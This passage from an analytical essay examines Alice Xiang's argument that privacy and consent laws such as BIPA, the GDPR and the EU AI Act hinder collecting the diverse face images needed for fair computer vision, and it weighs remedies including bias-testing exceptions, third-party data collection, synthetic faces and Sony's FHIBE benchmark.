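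People can sue under BIPA without showing any injury beyond the violation itself, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case about its photo-tagging feature. Xiang argues that the law influences developers far beyond Illinois because they can rarely tell which faces in a dataset belong to Illinois residents. The Microsoft ruling weakens her argument for companies outside Illinois that only download a dataset. It offers less protection to companies that scan photos uploaded by people in Illinois.

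The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data more broadly. Where a company relies on consent, people must give it freely and can later withdraw it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but when Xiang wrote, regulators had not explained what should happen to models derived from one trained on the person's photo. To honour a withdrawal, a company also has to know which images show that person, so it may have to keep identifying information it would otherwise delete. Paying people is also risky, because they could take the money and then withdraw consent, and if the company demanded a refund, that might mean the consent was never freely given.

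Xiang overstates the role of informed consent when she calls it "the one constant" in these privacy laws. She herself notes in a footnote that California's law requires only notice, with rights to see and delete the data, and that the GDPR allows companies to process some personal data on grounds other than consent, such as a legitimate interest.

Violating BIPA has become less expensive since her article. Illinois amended the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover damages only once, not for every scan. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to cases already pending. According to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*, each person can now recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and as much as $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally. A company that negligently scanned ten photos of each of 10,000 residents could once have faced a $100 million claim, compared with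 $10 million now. Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026) notes that the amendment did not change what companies must do to comply.

Courts are also still deciding suits over face data. On 30 September 2026 a judge refused to end a case about the faceprints that Apple's Photos app creates, holding that encrypted data in the cloud still counted as Apple's, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung by its phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Both cases concern products in use, so they do not settle how BIPA applies to training data.

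### Comparing the two kinds of harm

US courts have mainly justified biometric privacy claims by pointing to identity theft and surveillance. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), for example, a federal appeals court worried that Facebook's face templates could unlock someone's phone or identify them in a street camera's footage. Xiang replies that hackers can already fool face locks with publicly available photos, whether or not a developer has trained a model on them. She argues that surveillance depends on a reference set, the collection of known faces that a system compares with new ones, and that an unnamed Flickr photo in a training set does not serve that purpose.

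The distinction is useful, but collecting images can still cause harm. Xiang acknowledges that companies can reuse data and that reverse image search has made anonymous faces easier to identify, but she maintains that the harm occurs when someone is identified. Privacy law has a good reason to intervene earlier, though, since people may never learn that someone has identified them. Xiang also recognises that people can be harmed when their photos help build technology they oppose. Consent forms offer limited protection against this because people often cannot understand or negotiate them. Regulators could instead restrict what developers may build, but they would then have to decide which uses are acceptable.

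The harms of being mis-seen include worse service, security threats, lost opportunities or resources, and demeaning portrayals. When Florida used facial recognition to verify people claiming unemployment benefits, those it could not verify waited two to six hours for a video call. Xiang also imagines someone whose phone, train station, café and office all fail to recognise them in one day, which ends with them in the dark because the office lights do not detect anyone. She admits that this example is extreme, but each failure could be too minor to support a lawsuit even if together they made the person a second-class citizen. Under some privacy laws, by contrast, using a person's image without consent is itself a legal harm.

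### Would better recognition mean more surveillance?

Critics could object that better recognition of minorities will mainly help the police and other authorities track them. Xiang's 2021 conference abstract, *Being "Seen" vs. "Mis-seen"*, describes the related view that people missing from training data might escape mass surveillance.

Xiang answers that poor accuracy has not stopped the authorities from using facial recognition on people of colour. In 2019, police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after a false match. He spent ten days in jail and paid about $5,000 for his defence before the case collapsed. She adds that lawmakers can ban police use of facial recognition without giving up fairer pedestrian detection or camera focus.

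This is a good answer to the idea that being unseen keeps people safe, but it does not fully answer the objection. Suppose, with invented figures, that police run 1,000 searches for members of a minority, and 10% produce a false match and the rest are correct. Better training data cuts the error rate to 1%, and the police run 10,000 searches because they now trust the system. They still misidentify 100 people, but they correctly identify 9,900 instead of 900. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the police are looking for them. In China, for instance, companies have built systems to pick out ethnic minorities for surveillance.

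Bans would help, but Xiang notes that existing ones cover only certain places and agencies. Developers also routinely adapt general models to new tasks, so photos collected for a harmless purpose could contribute to a surveillance tool. Her case for collecting more images is therefore much stronger where the law also controls how people use the resulting systems.

### Generative AI

*Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI* (2024) extends Xiang's analysis to systems that create content. Their developers typically rely on vast amounts of uncurated data, much of it scraped from the web, so far more people may have their data collected without their consent. Fairness now also covers how a system portrays people, because skewed training data can produce biased output. For example, an image generator that draws every engineer as a man reinforces a stereotype, even though it has not failed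 to recognise anyone. Adding more scraped images does not fix this if they have the same skew.

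## Five ways to protect both privacy and fairness

Xiang's 2022 article ends with five possible ways to ease the conflict: exceptions to privacy law, participatory design, data collection by trusted third parties, technical measures, and a right against being mis-seen. She thinks exceptions would sacrifice the most and would rather pursue the others first, but the European Union has since adopted one exception and widened it.

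### Exceptions to privacy law

The broadest exception Xiang considers would relax consent rules for images used to train and test systems, but keep those rules for systems in use. Smaller companies would gain most, because they have no photo platforms of their own. But people would lose control over what developers build with their images. Another option is to limit biometric privacy law to high-stakes fields such as policing and employment. This is difficult because developers sell general-purpose tools. Amazon, for example, suggests using its face analysis software to choose a good profile picture, but a customer could in theory use the software's emotion recognition to monitor pupils or screen job applicants.

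Xiang prefers rules that depend on how easily someone could identify the people in the images, which would reward developers for blurring faces or storing names separately. She also suggests a narrower exception that would let companies collect demographic data solely to check their systems for bias.

The EU took this narrower approach in Article 10(5) of its 2024 AI Act. The article applied to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. It let them process special categories of personal data, including data about race and health, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It had to limit reuse of the sensitive data, pseudonymise it, control and document who had access, and keep it from other parties. It also had to record why it needed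 the data, and delete it after correcting the bias, or sooner if the retention period ended.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened this exception and replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities had asked in January for the wider exception to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test and all the earlier safeguards. Outside the high-risk category, the suspected bias must also be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination, so an app that only sorts some people's holiday photos badly might not qualify.

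The exception solves only part of Xiang's problem. It covers sensitive data, but a developer still has to comply with the GDPR when collecting the photographs themselves. The deletion rule and the ban on sharing also make it a poor basis for a permanent test set or a pool of data shared by several companies. As synthetic data improve, companies may find it harder to prove that they need real data.

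### Participatory design

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it. For an image dataset, they could decide what developers may build with it, how to describe the people in the pictures, and when to delete the pictures. Xiang cites Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru, who compare AI datasets with archives and want communities to help create the datasets.

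Xiang supports the idea but doubts that people would have the same incentive to take part. Someone may feel honoured to preserve their family's history in an archive, but few people feel that way about training data. The relevant community may also be the whole world. A school could consult local families about a security system, for instance, but the system's developer would probably start with a general model trained on pictures of people elsewhere. Companies therefore tend to ask for permission to use photos in any computer vision system, which leaves contributors with little say over what the companies build.

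In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) used a modest form of participation for FHIBE, a collection of photos for testing computer vision systems. The people pictured described their own ancestry, pronouns and appearance, and could write their own answers if the categories did not fit. But Sony set the dataset's purpose and terms of use.

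### Trusted third parties

Companies could instead leave data collection to a public body, a non-profit or a consortium. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed this for the sensitive data used in bias checks, and Xiang would extend it to the images themselves. She considers it promising, largely because of economies of scale. A consent form that complies with the law in many countries costs the same to draft whether a thousand people sign it or a million. For FHIBE, Sony spent about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, or about $44 for each published image. The same sum spread over a million images would be 45 cents each, although quality checks would cost more for a larger set.

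It is less clear who should hold the data. Xiang does not assume that a government body would have higher standards, because the US standards agency NIST has tested facial recognition on police mugshots and images of exploited children. She notes that a non-profit might hold the data, as Mozilla already does for voice recordings. Microsoft launched a platform called Trove in 2020 to collect images responsibly from paid contributors, but closed it in November 2021 after gathering about 60,000.

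Xiang suggests that companies, research institutions and governments could pool their money. Europe's experience with data intermediaries, which help people and organisations share data, is discouraging. The *5th compromise text* (2026), a draft of EU legislation hosted by the privacy group noyb, describes the existing rules as too strict for intermediaries to find a sustainable financial model. It also describes a planned European consent form for data donors as unnecessary. Developing a common form is the kind of fixed cost that Xiang hoped a third party could spread.

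A third party would probably divide legal liability rather than remove it. It would be responsible for getting valid consent and storing the images safely, but a developer that extracted face measurements from its own copy could still face a claim under BIPA if the consent did not cover that use. A consortium funded by developers would also depend on the companies it was supposed to police. Xiang expects such a body to take years to establish, and companies would still need some data of their own. For instance, a system for spotting shoplifters needs footage of people shoplifting.

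### Blurred and synthetic images

Someone may still be able to reconstruct a blurred face. Software also has to find a face before blurring it, which may involve processing biometric data without consent. Cutting the face out protects people better but makes the image useless for developing face recognition.

Even blurring the whole body can leave harmful information behind. In *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery*, Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied 25,232,608 dashcam images from New York City in which the supplier had obscured entire pedestrians. They imagined an authority that wanted to find street vendors and food delivery workers, many of whom are immigrants.

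They first used a general vision-language model to check whether each of 500,000 randomly chosen images contained a food truck. After checking the positive answers by hand, they used the results to train a faster detector. It processed the full dataset in 36 hours on a single graphics processor and flagged 196,183 images. At a stricter setting, 90% of its detections in a test were correct, though it missed half of the trucks. To find delivery workers, they used the general model to look for cyclists with a box on their back, and about 70% of the detections they checked were correct. They also inferred the presence of protesters, nurses and people in religious dress.

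The researchers did not try to identify individuals, and blurring the people beside a food truck does not hide the truck. The results still reveal a weakness in Xiang's suggestion that privacy rules should depend on how identifiable people are, because police could use these images to choose where to look for unlicensed vendors without knowing anyone's name.

In federated learning, each person's device trains a copy of the model on their photos and sends back the resulting model updates, while the photos stay on the device. This helps people who want to contribute but do not trust a company with their pictures. It may not protect the company from lawsuits, because in *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021) a federal judge rejected Apple's argument that BIPA did not apply to face data stored only on users' devices.

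Synthetic images show people who do not exist. When Xiang wrote, she doubted that they were realistic or varied enough to replace photographs, and noted that the models generating them were usually trained on pictures of real people. Her first objection is now considerably weaker. In *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues reviewed 25 synthetic face datasets. Recognition models trained on the best one achieved 95.67% accuracy, compared with 94.70% for models trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photos. CASIA-WebFace is fairly easy to beat, however, because it dates from 2014 and has about 500,000 images, while the largest real datasets have hundreds of millions. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) reports that the newest synthetic datasets can match or exceed real ones for training, but *SteerFace* (2026) still reports a significant gap between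 the two.

Bias has been harder to remove. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic faces usually performed worst on African faces, and that generators still relied on real images, often collected without consent. *SteerFace* reports that the average face in leading synthetic datasets differs visibly from the average in real photos. Better accuracy does not necessarily reduce bias, either. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) used synthetic low-quality images to make recognition more accurate, but did not consistently narrow the gaps between African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian subjects in how often the system mistook one person for another.

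Deliberate balancing is more effective. *SynthFaces* (2026) controlled the demographic mix of its synthetic people, and models trained on the dataset performed more equally across groups. *SynthFaces* also warns that faces may be less realistic or less varied when they have combinations of characteristics that were rare in the generator's training data. A developer can easily generate more synthetic pictures of a small minority, but their quality may still depend on how many real members of that minority the generator learned from.

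### A right against being mis-seen

Xiang's last proposal is to give people legal protection when computer vision fails them. Product liability law offers little help because it mainly covers physical injury and property damage. A system that works for nearly everyone may not count as unreasonably dangerous, even if it regularly fails one group, and the industry has no agreed standard of acceptable performance. A company sued for negligence could also say that privacy and anti-discrimination law had discouraged it from collecting the data needed to test its product.

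The new right could guarantee everyone a minimum level of performance, or it could forbid a system to perform significantly worse for one group, which Xiang describes as protection against disparate impact. People could enforce the right by suing companies, or a government agency could audit the companies' systems. Audits would help because one person cannot tell whether a product is biased or works badly for everyone. If the law relied on private lawsuits, Xiang would want companies to disclose information about their systems, ideally including how well they work for each group.

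Most US anti-discrimination laws cover particular areas of life, such as employment, lending or education. The right Xiang proposes would instead cover a technology wherever people encounter it. She finds a precedent in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which protects people in everyday places such as restaurants. A café that refused to serve Asian customers would break the law, but one whose payment camera often failed to recognise them might not.

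Xiang's imagined day, in which one system after another fails to recognise the same person, illustrates why small errors matter. Sony AI's *When Privacy and Fairness Collide* (2024), a summary of her article, similarly mentions phones, payment systems and security monitors at work. Suppose, with invented figures, that people use facial recognition 20 times a day to unlock phones, pay for things and enter buildings, and that it fails 1% of the time for most people but 4% for one minority. If the failures are independent, about 18% of the majority will experience at least one on a given day, compared with 56% of the minority.

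Whether this breaches the right depends on how a court measures the disparity. The minority's failure rate is four times as high, but its success rate is 96% against 99%, which sounds nearly equal. Test conditions matter too, since Xiang warns that a system good at matching mugshots may do badly with grainy surveillance footage. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a café is responsible for a payment system it bought from someone else. Because several companies contribute to the bad day, audits or class actions would probably work better than individual lawsuits.

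The EU AI Act comes close to this right by requiring providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct harmful bias, but this duty does not give people a general right to equally good recognition. Article 4a also states that it creates no obligation to check other systems, so if a phone's face lock is not classed as high-risk, its maker may use the exception to check for bias but does not have to. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. During the negotiations, both the Council and the Parliament favoured starting dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

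Xiang acknowledges that her proposed right against being mis-seen would not make consent easier to obtain. Without clearer rules on data collection, a company could be liable both for mis-seeing people from minority groups and for collecting the images it needed to correct the problem.

### FHIBE as a test of consent

FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, shows what a well-funded company can collect with people's consent. Xiang's team at Sony AI published it in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, with 44.7% of the images from Africa and 4.4% from Europe. Data vendors recruited adults who submitted photos of themselves, sometimes with a second person. All participants signed a consent form, and the researchers used an image generator to paint over bystanders. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times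 the local minimum wage for the time involved.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony has committed to handling requests within 30 days (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). It then issues a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one, but it has to rely on them to do so. Withdrawal also does not affect publications or technology that others have already derived from the images.

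Sony did not recruit residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington, California or mainland China. Illinois, Texas and Washington have biometric privacy laws, so legal risk is a plausible explanation. If so, the exclusions support Xiang's view that such laws can discourage data collection even when people consent. Participants also had to pass a short English test, because all the project materials were in English.

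The vendors supplied 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, but Sony published only 36% of them. It rejected 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms and another 3,848 because the person submitting them might not have been the person shown. Each published image therefore cost about $30, not counting fixed costs or the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the project over two to three years. At that rate, a million usable images would cost about $30 million.

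Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay encouraged some of the fraud. Vendors offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of them. Removing suspicious images made the dataset less balanced, because those images more often showed older people and people with lighter skin. The team then searched online for a random sample of 400 of the remaining subjects, found 14 of them and removed their images. It estimated from this that about 3.5% of subjects were suspicious.

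FHIBE has nevertheless helped to explain a disparity in face verification. Three models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and the team traced the difference to greater variation in their hairstyles. A developer could therefore make a model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more pictures of women. This qualifies Xiang's 2022 argument, because a small set of carefully described images can sometimes reduce the need for a large one.

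FHIBE is still far too small to train a leading recognition model. Apple used nearly 100,000 times as many images for Face ID. FHIBE's terms also prohibit training, except for methods of detecting or reducing bias. The dataset is also small for some kinds of testing. Dividing the images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. If errors were independent, a model that fails on 4% of a group's photos would have about a 69% chance of making no mistakes on nine of them.

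The images are also easier for models to process than many found online, since people usually stand near the camera and in the centre of the frame. Models performed better on FHIBE than on scraped datasets in many tasks, so a good score may understate how often a system fails in everyday use. The terms of use forbid evaluating law enforcement tools with FHIBE, so a developer cannot use it to check the kind of system that led to Nijeer Parks's arrest.
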